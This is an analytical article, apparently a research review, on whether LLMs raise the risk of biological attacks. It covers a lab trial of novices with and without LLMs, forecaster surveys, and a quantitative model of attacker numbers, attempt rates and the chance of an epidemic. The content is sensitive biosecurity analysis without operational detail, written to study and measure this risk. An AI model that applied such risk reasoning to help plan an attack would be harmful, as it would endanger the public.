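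Participants' partial progress also suggests a modest benefit. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of the cloning task. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. LLM users were more likely to start tasks and got further with them, so a longer trial might have found a larger difference in completed tasks. But the same final steps might also have continued to stop them.

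### Why LLMs did not help more

Bad advice from the LLMs partly explains the cloning result. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the physical work.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their count, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

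If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group (32%) would have completed the cloning task, twice the actual rate. This is probably an overestimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at the physical work. Still, the original results made hand skill look like a bigger obstacle than it was. Models from 2026 give better advice and also handle poorly written questions better.

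How participants used the LLMs may also have limited the benefit. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Participants who used LLMs more did not do noticeably better at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

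Participants' ability seems to have mattered about as much as access to an LLM. For cell culture, scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success, and LLM access with about 1.8 times. The trial measured the effect on an average volunteer, but an unusually able or determined person might have gained more from the same models. The researchers found no sign that LLMs helped stronger participants more, but the trial had too few participants to rule this out.

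Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, says in an essay for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. A trial may underestimate them if participants are slow to learn how to use a model well, or if other developers take months to build tools that make it more useful. But a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without arousing suspicion, and an LLM that helps with supplied equipment may help less with improvised equipment. Righetti still thinks the result means the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests.

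### What the forecasters expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, before the results were known. The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
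| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do, and all expected LLMs to help. The superforecasters came closest, especially for novices without LLMs, where their median was less than two percentage points too high.

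The virologists made the least accurate predictions, which is surprising because they had the most experience of laboratory work. They may have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, or they may have been thinking of good students, who have supervisors and colleagues to consult.

The ranking depends partly on the measure. The virologists overestimated the novices' ability more than any other group, but expected the smallest relative benefit from LLMs. Their medians imply that LLMs make success 1.33 times as likely, almost the same as the trial's combined estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed, but the virologists' close match with the trial is a reason not to conclude that they know little about how useful LLMs are.

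The differences between the groups of forecasters were also not statistically significant. The clearest difference was that virologists gave a higher forecast for the LLM group than the other forecasters did (p = 0.065). If virologists and the other forecasters held the same views, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in fifteen. The evidence of a difference between superforecasters and all the experts was much weaker (p = 0.24 for the LLM group and p = 0.73 for the internet group).

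Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers many times to see how often the ranking changed. In more than 75% of the samples, the superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The ranking is therefore likely but not certain, and it comes from forecasts of a single trial.

### How the result changed estimates of the risk

The forecasters had also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

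The small change is reasonable. The trial tested only whether novices could do certain laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models, whereas the forecasts were for 2028 and also covered accidents, states and trained scientists. A forecaster who had never expected an inexperienced attacker to cause the outbreak had little reason to change their estimate. The forecasters lowered their estimates of an outbreak much less than their estimates of novices' ability to complete the full process of making a virus.

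In the first survey, the interquartile range for all 77 forecasters ran from 0.005% to 1%. Parry and colleagues report that the ranges were "substantially narrower" in the second survey. They suggest that the trial's results and the other participants' forecasts brought people closer to agreement. These two influences are hard to separate. Evidence about novices' skill could resolve a real disagreement, but people who see that their forecasts are far from the others' may also move towards the middle without learning anything new about the risk.

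Forecasters' accuracy about the trial was only loosely related to their estimates of the outbreak risk. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 people who forecast the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18% in the first survey and 0.10% in the second. Six lowered their estimates, eight made no change and one raised theirs. They were somewhat less worried than the full panel, but their interquartile range in the first survey still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%.

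The trial is also relevant to the median expert's 1.5% estimate in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Participants in the trial could use o3, which already met the condition for that estimate. Forecasters who gave a high estimate because they expected such a model to quickly make novices competent now have a reason to lower it. The trial is less relevant to forecasters who were thinking of trained biologists, or who saw the test result as a sign of rapid AI progress.

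### Why a fivefold gain in skill only doubled the estimated risk

Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the LLM group completed the core tasks, the median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3%. The estimate rose to about 0.7% if 25% did, compared with 5% of the internet group, and to 1.3% if half did. A fivefold increase in the LLM group's success rate, from 5% to 25%, therefore slightly more than doubled the estimated risk.

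Much of the difference could come from outbreaks that have nothing to do with novices. Suppose that novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% risk, and that states, trained scientists and accidents account for the other 0.2. If novices become five times as likely to succeed and nothing else changes, the total is

0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%.

If they become ten times as likely to succeed, it is

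0.2% + 10 × 0.1% = 1.2%.

These totals are close to the median forecasts of 0.7% and 1.3%, but the forecasters may not have reasoned this way. Some may think that novices contribute much less than a third of today's risk. If so, the increase in their forecasts must come partly from something else, such as the inference that an AI system able to teach novices would also help people with more training.

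Few people want to cause an epidemic, but that would not explain the difference by itself, because an obstacle that AI leaves unchanged does not affect the relative increase. Some forecasters may, however, have expected newly capable people to be less likely than already capable people to try, or to succeed at the remaining stages.

A fivefold gain on the trial's tasks might also mean a smaller gain in the ability to make a dangerous virus, since an attacker would have to combine the steps and obtain everything Active Site supplied. However, most forecasters thought success on these tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make an influenza virus over several months, and more weakly with the risk of an outbreak.

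### Forecasts for later trials

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted the results of a repeat trial. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026 (interquartile range 6% to 7.5%) and 11% in 2030 (8% to 15%). Even the 2030 figure was below the median forecast of 27% they had made for 2025 before seeing the results.

The close agreement about 2026 suggests that many forecasters took the observed success rate and added a little. In a group of 77, the difference between 6% and 7.5% is about one person, so chance alone could easily put the result outside that range. Better models could also have a large effect, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong choices at the computer had stopped about half of the people who reached that stage of the cloning task. The forecasters did not have that analysis, which came out in November 2026.

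No one appears to have published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models. In an essay for METR, Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months. Four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, and its results appeared about six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million, but most of that was fixed, so adding another model would cost relatively little. Staffing was the greater difficulty, since preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year.

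### Other hands-on trials

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a more favourable result for AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes how ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein, a task that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

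If the model had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. The figures for the second attempt are also unclear. Four of the five people with the model succeeded within two attempts. The paper gives the total for the other group as three, but reports only one more success in that group on the second attempt. Staff helped people who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference between the groups.

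The trial is more useful as evidence about the AI's advice. In early sessions, the organisers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. The researchers concluded that future studies should focus on how AI helps or misleads people, because trials of this kind will usually be too small to measure how large the effect is.

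The two trials also had opposite problems with difficulty. The Los Alamos task was easy enough for some people to complete without AI, which left less room for AI to improve the result. At Active Site, the cloning and virus production tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished them. A repeat might be more informative if it used tasks of intermediate difficulty or gave participants more time.

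Newer tools may teach physical skills better than a chatbot does. LabOS, developed by Le Cong and colleagues, gives people guidance through smart goggles as they work. In Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, Cong reports that junior scientists with a week's training on the system obtained results indistinguishable from those of experts. However, they were already scientists, and the comparison covered only one procedure. Without a similar group trained for a week by other means, it is hard to know how much the goggles helped.

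Recent tests of new AI models still rely heavily on work outside a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or another model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small and included an outlier. The company was also in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models. According to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 includes an evaluation by Sequitur Research of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. A simulation doesn't depend on a novice's manual skill, but it also leaves out many of the ways real experiments fail.

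The largest gap in the evidence is how much LLMs help trained biologists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, describes the findings on laboratory tasks as mixed and suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows. No published hands-on trial seems to have compared biologists working with and without an LLM. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now, but expects them to be harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to judge when they attempt something new instead of following an established method.

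## How many people would try, and how often an attack would spread

Laboratory trials can measure whether beginners are able to do the work, but most people who could make a virus would never want to, and a released virus might infect only a handful of people. Righetti's 2025 model includes a number for each step that Peppin and colleagues describe, from malicious intention to release, for attackers who work alone or in groups of up to five. The numbers for motive and spread affect the result as much as those for laboratory skill, but they are based on much less evidence.

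### How the model works

Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic by multiplying five quantities:

number of people × laboratory success rate × operational success rate × attempt rate × chance that a release becomes an epidemic

The operational success rate is the share of people able to do the laboratory work who could also manage everything else, including avoiding arrest. The attempt rate counts people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus for an attack. Righetti gives a release a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people. The other values depend on a person's training. The laboratory rates come mainly from the expert estimates described earlier.

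| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, with more capable AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people a year, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year, with more capable AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

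Righetti bases the numbers of people on US degree statistics. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant US doctorate. Righetti multiplies this by 16 for the equivalent number of graduating classes with up-to-date skills, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to extend the US figure to the world. The result is about 87,000, which Righetti raises to 150,000 after rounding and comparing it with private estimates. An error of a factor of two here would matter much less than the uncertainty in the attempt rate.

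To estimate the chance of operational success, Righetti looked at other crimes. Lone attackers are often careless, and in one study 76% of them leaked something about their plans. Only two of 32 plots to kill a US president since the Second World War injured the target. Careful criminals do much better, with 18 of 23 sophisticated high-value heists succeeding. Past terrorist plots suggest a success rate of about 20% for an average novice.

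As with DNA orders, people who could already do the laboratory work should do better than average. Suppose half of all would-be attackers are capable people with a 40% chance of operational success, and the other half have no chance. The average is 20%, but if only the capable half can make a virus, the rate that belongs in the calculation is 40%. Righetti adjusts the rates upwards for this reason, by judgement rather than by formula. (The summary tables label these figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as the share who succeed.)

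The expected number of attacks a year, written as a percentage, is then:

PhDs: 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million = 0.60%

Science graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million = 0.16%

Everyone else: 200 million × 0.1% × 26% × 0.01 per million = 0.05%

These add up to about 0.8% a year, or one attack about every 120 years. Multiplying by the 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic gives about 0.16% a year, or one epidemic in roughly 600 years. Righetti's published figure is 0.15%, which differs slightly because it comes from 100,000 simulated runs that drew each value from a range, not from multiplying the central values. For the same reason, the number of people who could carry out an attack is 89,000 in the simulations but about 124,000 by direct multiplication.

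Biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of this risk, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted. They are far more likely to succeed, and Righetti also assumes they are ten times as likely as other science graduates to try.

### What AI changes

The scenario with more capable AI has two conditions. In a three-month laboratory trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. In a separate test, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores seven out of nine. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

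Righetti assumes that an AI system this useful to graduates would also double biologists' success rate and raise everyone else's tenfold. The operational rates stay the same, even though the scenario includes help with planning, because AI would also bring less exceptional people through the laboratory stage, and they would be more likely to make mistakes elsewhere. Righetti assumes that these two effects roughly cancel out.

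The calculation becomes:

PhDs: 150,000 × 40% × 67% × 0.3 per million = 1.2%

Science graduates: 20 million × 11% × 26% × 0.06 per million = 3.4%

Everyone else: 200 million × 1% × 26% × 0.02 per million = 1.0%

The total chance of an attack is about 5.7% a year, or about one every 18 years, and the chance of an epidemic is about 1.1% a year. Science graduates now account for 60% of the risk and biologists for about 20%.

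Part of this increase comes from attempt rates, which double for everyone except biologists. Righetti reasons that more people would be willing to try if they knew AI had greatly improved their chances. The effect of this assumption depends on how skill changes.

| What changes | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| Attempt rates only | 0.20% |
| Laboratory success only | 0.69% |
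| Both | 1.14% |

Doubling the attempt rates adds 0.04 percentage points to the estimated risk if laboratory skill stays as it is, but 0.45 points if AI has already made many more people capable. Almost half of the total increase therefore depends on a guess about how would-be attackers would respond to better AI, which no laboratory trial could test.

Three of the model's eleven reviewers thought a change in the attempt rates was too speculative to include. But the assumption could also be too cautious. With AI, science graduates would have an 11% chance of laboratory success, more than half of biologists' current chance, yet Righetti assumes that they would try only a fifth as often as biologists. If they tried equally often, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 3.9%. AI could close much of the difference in attempt rates if biologists try more often because they expect to succeed,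 but it might change little if they do so because they spend their working lives thinking about viruses.

If everyone without a biology doctorate became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changed, Righetti's figures would give a yearly risk of 0.33%, twice the baseline. This is close to the forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected, in which a fivefold gain in novices' skill only doubled the risk.

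### The eleven reviewers

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, but deliberately included some with opposing views. One was Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, a 2013 book on assessments of bioweapons threats. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers in its 2025 survey, and Righetti did not know their views beforehand. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work.

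The reviewers began with quick guesses about the final results. They then read a draft of the report and gave a low and a high estimate of each quantity for each type of attacker. They could see the overall estimate their answers implied in an interactive version of the model, and give a different one if they disagreed. Finally, they saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

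Across all eleven, the median yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% in the AI scenario. Their median low and high estimates were 0.01% and 1% at baseline, and 0.1% and 3.3% with AI. The experts' median rose threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%, a smaller relative increase than the whole group's. Their estimate of the number of capable people rose about fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti's rises elevenfold.

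These results are fairly close to Righetti's own, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read Righetti's figures and reasoning before giving most of their answers. People tend to stay near a number they have seen, especially when they have little other information. Righetti accepts this and describes the exercise as a complement to the larger 2025 survey, whose participants did not see Righetti's estimates.

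The disagreement among the reviewers is more informative, because it persisted even though they had all read the same draft. Reviewers within each group, experts and superforecasters alike, differed from one another by much more than the two group medians differed. In several cases, one reviewer's entire range lay above another's. The ranges were also wider for questions further from the laboratory. The typical range covered a factor of about ten for the number of capable people and about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic.

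The superforecasters were consistently the less worried group in the 2022 tournament, but not here. Their median range for the rate at which science graduates would attempt an attack was 0.01 to 1 per million, with a top end about three times Righetti's.

Some reviewers doubted the method. Several said they could not separate operational success from laboratory success. One warned that a person who can handle the science "may be terrible at operational security issues", which is a reason to adjust the operational rate upwards less than Righetti does. Another thought that multiplying so many estimates would compound any errors. Reviewers could allow for this in their overall estimates, and several gave figures that differed somewhat from what their inputs implied.

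### Why someone would or would not try

Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that very few people want to start an epidemic. Several still thought that an attempt once in a generation was plausible. The experts disagreed mostly about whether there have been no past attempts because people lacked the desire or because they lacked the means.

Most terrorists want attention for a cause or a concession from a government, rather than as many deaths as possible, and a bomb or an assassination is simpler and easier to aim than a biological attack. An infectious disease would also kill the attacker's own supporters. According to Righetti, this may be why al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person.

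That reasoning applies less well to people acting alone, who have fewer allies to protect. Righetti cites a 2018 study by Torres, who collected statements from people who wanted humanity to disappear or shrink drastically. Some belonged to apocalyptic groups, others hated people in general, and others believed nature would be better off without humans. A few explicitly welcomed the idea of a new disease. Some of the statements were probably not serious, and posting one online takes far less effort than months of laboratory work.

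Ted Kaczynski and the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo came up in the interviews as past attackers who might have chosen a virus if the biology had been more accessible. Kaczynski was a former mathematics professor who posted bombs to people he associated with industrial society, and Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did try to make biological weapons. Nobody can check what either would have done. The Norwegian ultranationalist described by Brent and McKelvey is similarly ambiguous, since he had the patience for difficult technical work but used it to build a bomb.

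The difficulty of a biological attack may deter people from trying one. Lone attackers usually choose simple plots, and no terrorist has successfully used an infectious virus. But some people might want to be the first, because a new kind of attack would attract more attention. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity, but later went ahead with it.

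Motives also change with events. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s, so a low rate in one decade may not continue into the next. Publicity seems to encourage people to imitate some other kinds of violence, and coverage of AI and bioweapons could conceivably do the same. However, the COVID-19 pandemic does not appear to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons, and one reviewer expected people's memories of it to discourage attackers.

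The reviewers also disagreed about whether scientists are more dangerous than other people. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to become extremists, partly because they tend to be better off, while two thought they were more likely to. The best-known case supporting the minority view is Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins already had the skill and worked with anthrax every day, which shows why Righetti gives biologists a higher rate, although one case cannot establish a rate.

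### Estimating the attempt rate

Righetti quantified these arguments by comparing an attempt to cause an epidemic with other rare acts of violence. The table converts the figures to attempts or attacks per million people per year.

| Comparison | Rate per million a year |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by commercial pilots, worldwide | 0.3 |
| Public mass shootings, United States | 0.015 |
| Recorded pursuit of biological agents by people with degrees | 0.01 |
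| Plots to kill a US president | 0.0025 |
| Estimate based on extremist beliefs, United States | 0.0005 |
| Righetti's rate for biology PhDs | 0.3 |
| Righetti's rate for science graduates | 0.03 |

For the estimate based on beliefs, Righetti uses the size of online communities to estimate that about 330,000 Americans hold views that might justify an epidemic, of whom about 27,000 would accept violence. Righetti then applies the rates at which other extremists act on their beliefs, and assumes that between 10% and 50% of those who act would choose a pandemic. This gives one attempt every ten years among 210 million people. Righetti treats this as a minimum because it leaves out people without an ideology, but the estimate relies on so many guesses that it could also be too high.

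The comparisons make the rate for science graduates look high. Righetti writes that epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings, but the rate of 0.03 per million is about twice the US rate of public mass shootings. The record of shootings is fairly complete, whereas someone could spend a month on a failed biology project without anyone finding out. This difference in detection could justify a higher figure, but only if the difference were very large.

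One of the comparisons also appears to contain an arithmetic error. There have been 32 plots against US presidents since the Second World War, among an adult population that averaged about 175 million. An appendix to Righetti's report correctly converts this to one plot per 400 million person-years (one person-year is one person living for one year). The main text instead gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million, which is some forty times too high. Righetti set the final rates by judgement, so it is unclear how much this figure influenced them or the reviewers who read the draft.

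The same appendix averages the comparisons to estimate that about one person in a billion would make a serious attempt in a given year, or 0.001 per million. Using that rate for everyone except biologists, and doubling it with AI as before, gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.12% at baseline and 0.28% in the AI scenario. The baseline hardly changes, because it depends mostly on biologists, but the effect of AI falls from a sevenfold increase to little more than a doubling. The claim that AI would greatly multiply the risk therefore depends heavily on how often people outside biology would try.

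The main argument for a higher rate is that public records miss many attempts. Applying Righetti's rate for science graduates to all 20 million of them gives about 18 attempts in thirty years. A database of terrorist plots lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins, and perhaps half of those people had degrees. Most of them were not trying to start an epidemic, so the model assumes that the great majority of attempts never became public.

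The public record may miss many attempts. Local police forces in the United States do not have to report every extremist plot they stop, and the authorities may keep some cases secret. For one plant toxin, the public record suggests about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. If records of attempts to cause an epidemic were equally incomplete, a figure of 18 would not be surprising. However, a crude poison takes less time and skill to make than a virus, so more people probably try to make one and give up unnoticed. Governments with access to secret records could check this better than outside researchers.

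The experts and superforecasters in the 2025 survey gave much higher attempt rates. They estimated what proportion of biologists with doctorates, and of science graduates, would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people. Righetti summarises the answers for biologists as roughly one to 100 per million. The answers for science graduates ran from 0.01 to 100 per million, a ten-thousandfold range. Two people gave answers that implied a rate of one in a thousand.

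Among 150,000 biologists, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 150 attempts every year. Even the middle of the range for biologists, about ten per million, is hard to reconcile with the participants' overall forecasts. With Righetti's other values, it would mean an attack by a biologist about every five years and a 4% yearly chance of an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in the same survey gave only a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic from any source. That question had a higher threshold of 100,000 deaths, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of more than tenfold.

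Righetti suspects that some participants misread the question. Others may have found it hard to distinguish one in 100,000 from one in ten million, since both feel very small. Righetti treated the answers as an upper limit and gave more weight to the comparisons with other violence. The final 90% range for biologists still spans a factor of a hundred, from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million.

### Whether a released virus would spread

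A virus causes a growing outbreak only if each infected person passes it to more than one other person on average. Most viruses do not spread that well in humans, and immunity from earlier infections or vaccines can stop a virus that once did. Someone who made a virus might therefore release it and infect almost nobody.

Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying three probabilities: a 40% chance that at least one virus already described in the scientific literature could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would choose such a virus, and an 80% chance that it would then spread widely enough. The result is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%, with a 90% range of 10% to 40%. The estimate relies largely on private conversations with experts. Righetti published few details because they could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot check this part of the model as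 they can the others.

The 40% figure summarizes deeply divided answers. When asked in the 2025 survey whether a suitable virus was already known, both experts and superforecasters gave answers that fell into two clusters, one low and one high, with few in between. An average of such answers can be misleading because it may be far from what anyone believes. If half of a group says 5% and the other half says 90%, the mean is 47.5%.

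Participants disagreed partly because of how the question was worded. Those who answered above 95% sometimes pointed to viruses that had caused pandemics, although a virus that spread in an unprotected population may not spread in one with immunity. Others were unsure whether to account for quarantines and other public health measures, which they were meant to include. Righetti therefore gave the survey little weight on this point.

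The rest of the disagreement is difficult to settle with evidence. Animal experiments cannot reliably predict how a virus will spread among people, and the experiment that could would be unethical. Accidental releases provide some evidence. One reviewer noted that they have usually spread very little, but no attacker had chosen those viruses for their ability to spread. Specialists still dispute whether laboratory accidents caused some large outbreaks.

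Whether a suitable virus exists is the same for all attackers, while the chance of avoiding arrest differs from one attacker to the next. The model's central estimate therefore lies between two quite different possibilities. If no known virus could cause an epidemic, the risk from this kind of attack is close to zero however many people try. If at least one could, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic is 50% × 80%, or 40%, and the yearly risk is about 0.3% at baseline and 2.3% in the AI scenario.

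This also affects how the risk builds up over time. If five attackers each released a virus, and every release had an independent 16% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic would be 58%. If there were instead a 40% chance that a suitable virus exists, and each release had a 40% chance of success if it does, the figure would be 37%. Several failed attacks would also be evidence that the low cluster of experts was right, although they might just mean that the attackers had chosen unsuitable viruses.

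Righetti's model gives every attacker the same 20% chance at this stage, whatever their training, but the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the chance should depend on training. Several reviewers expected a trained biologist to choose a more dangerous virus and handle it better. One pointed out that state weapons programmes had to work hard to turn an organism into a usable weapon. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought this would be much less of an obstacle with a virus that spreads by itself.

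If the reviewers are right about training, AI would increase the risk by less, because most of the people it made capable would be less likely to cause an epidemic if they attacked. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an epidemic is 20% for an attack by a biologist, 10% for one by a science graduate and 5% for one by anybody else. With Righetti's other values, the yearly risk would rise four- to fivefold, from 0.14% to 0.64%. The latter figure is close to the reviewers' median of 0.6% in the AI scenario.

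AI might also help attackers choose a virus. In another scenario, a team of experts uses AI to design a virus that most members of a government-appointed panel think could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. Righetti then raises the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the simulated yearly risk rises from 1.05% to 1.3%. The median expert reviewer's estimate rose from 0.6% to 0.8%. Some reviewers did not change their answers. One thought a known virus already met the description, and another noted that vaccine developers could start sooner if they had the design from the beginning.

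## How reliable the estimates are

The outcome in 2028 will show little about whether 0.3% was a good forecast. If there is no epidemic, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both seem right. Even if the risk were 1.5% every year, there would be about a 5% chance of going 200 years without an epidemic. However, researchers can already compare some of the forecasters' other predictions with what happened, and can check whether the forecasters' answers are consistent with one another.

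### Errors in opposite directions

AI did well on a written test sooner than forecasters expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than forecasters had predicted. Most participants in the 2025 survey thought no LLM would match the best team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030, but o3 did so in April 2025. The median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' study expected LLMs to more than double novices' success rate, but the trial showed no clear benefit.

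Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a similar pair of errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

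One possible reason is that software can improve without anyone building a factory or learning a manual skill. But a handful of questions is too few to establish a general rule, and the laboratory forecasts were wrong partly because forecasters overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

The capability arrived years early, which brings forward any risk that comes with it. But that risk is probably smaller than participants thought, if they assumed that a model with such a score would be good at teaching laboratory work. For example, if a forecaster attributed the whole increase from 0.3% to 1.5% to help for novices, and now thinks this help is only a quarter as large, their conditional estimate would fall to 0.6%.

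### The consistency check

A forecaster is coherent if their answers obey the rules of probability. Let E be an epidemic in 2028 and C be the condition that an LLM matches the top team of virologists. A coherent forecaster's baseline must satisfy

P(E) = P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(C) can be at most P(E) / P(E | C), which is 20% for the survey's medians. A forecaster could give 20% only if they thought an epidemic was impossible without the capability. If they put the risk without the capability at 0.2%, their P(C) would have to be (0.3 − 0.2) / (1.5 − 0.2), or about 8%.

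A figure that low was plausible at the time of the survey. The scenario assumed that the LLM achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026, but the median respondent did not expect that until after 2030. The survey's medians therefore look consistent with one another.

However, group medians do not have to be consistent, even if every member of the group is. The table shows three invented forecasters.

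| Forecaster | Chance of the capability | Risk with it | Risk without it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.24% |
| B | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| C | 60% | 3% | 0.1% | 1.84% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.30% |

All three are coherent, but a person who gave the median answers would not be, because those answers imply a baseline of 0.8%. The median chance of the capability is B's, while the median risk given the capability is A's, and A thinks the capability unlikely. Incoherent forecasters can also produce consistent medians, so a proper check would have to compare each participant's own answers with one another.

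### Why the estimate was still 0.3%

A coherent forecaster who learns only that the condition holds should replace their baseline with their conditional estimate. By August 2025, o3's VCT result was about four months old, yet the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed that month gave a median of 0.3%. Neither study compares this figure with the earlier 1.5%, so the explanations below are inferences from the published results.

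Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two groups' estimates. About three-quarters of the later panel gave 1% or less, whereas half of the earlier experts gave at least 1.5% for the VCT scenario. Groups of 77 and 46 people with the same views would rarely differ that much. The wording doesn't explain the difference either, because the later question's broader definition should have raised the estimate.

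The two panels may have had different views from the start. Superforecasters made up 39% of the later panel, but this is probably not the main reason for any difference, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the earlier survey. The two groups of experts may have differed more. The earlier group included people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and the later one included 17 virologists. If the later panel was initially less worried, its members might have given 0.06% before o3 and then raised their estimates fivefold, consistent with the earlier survey. This can't be checked because nobody surveyed them before o3.

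Another possibility is that the test result meant less than people had expected. Participants in the earlier survey had to suppose that an LLM achieved the result in early 2026, years before most of them expected it. They may have assumed that such a model would be far more capable than o3 in other ways. By August, forecasters had had months to see what o3 could and could not do, so a coherent forecaster could settle on a figure well below 1.5%. But the later panel still expected LLMs to more than double novices' success rate in a laboratory.

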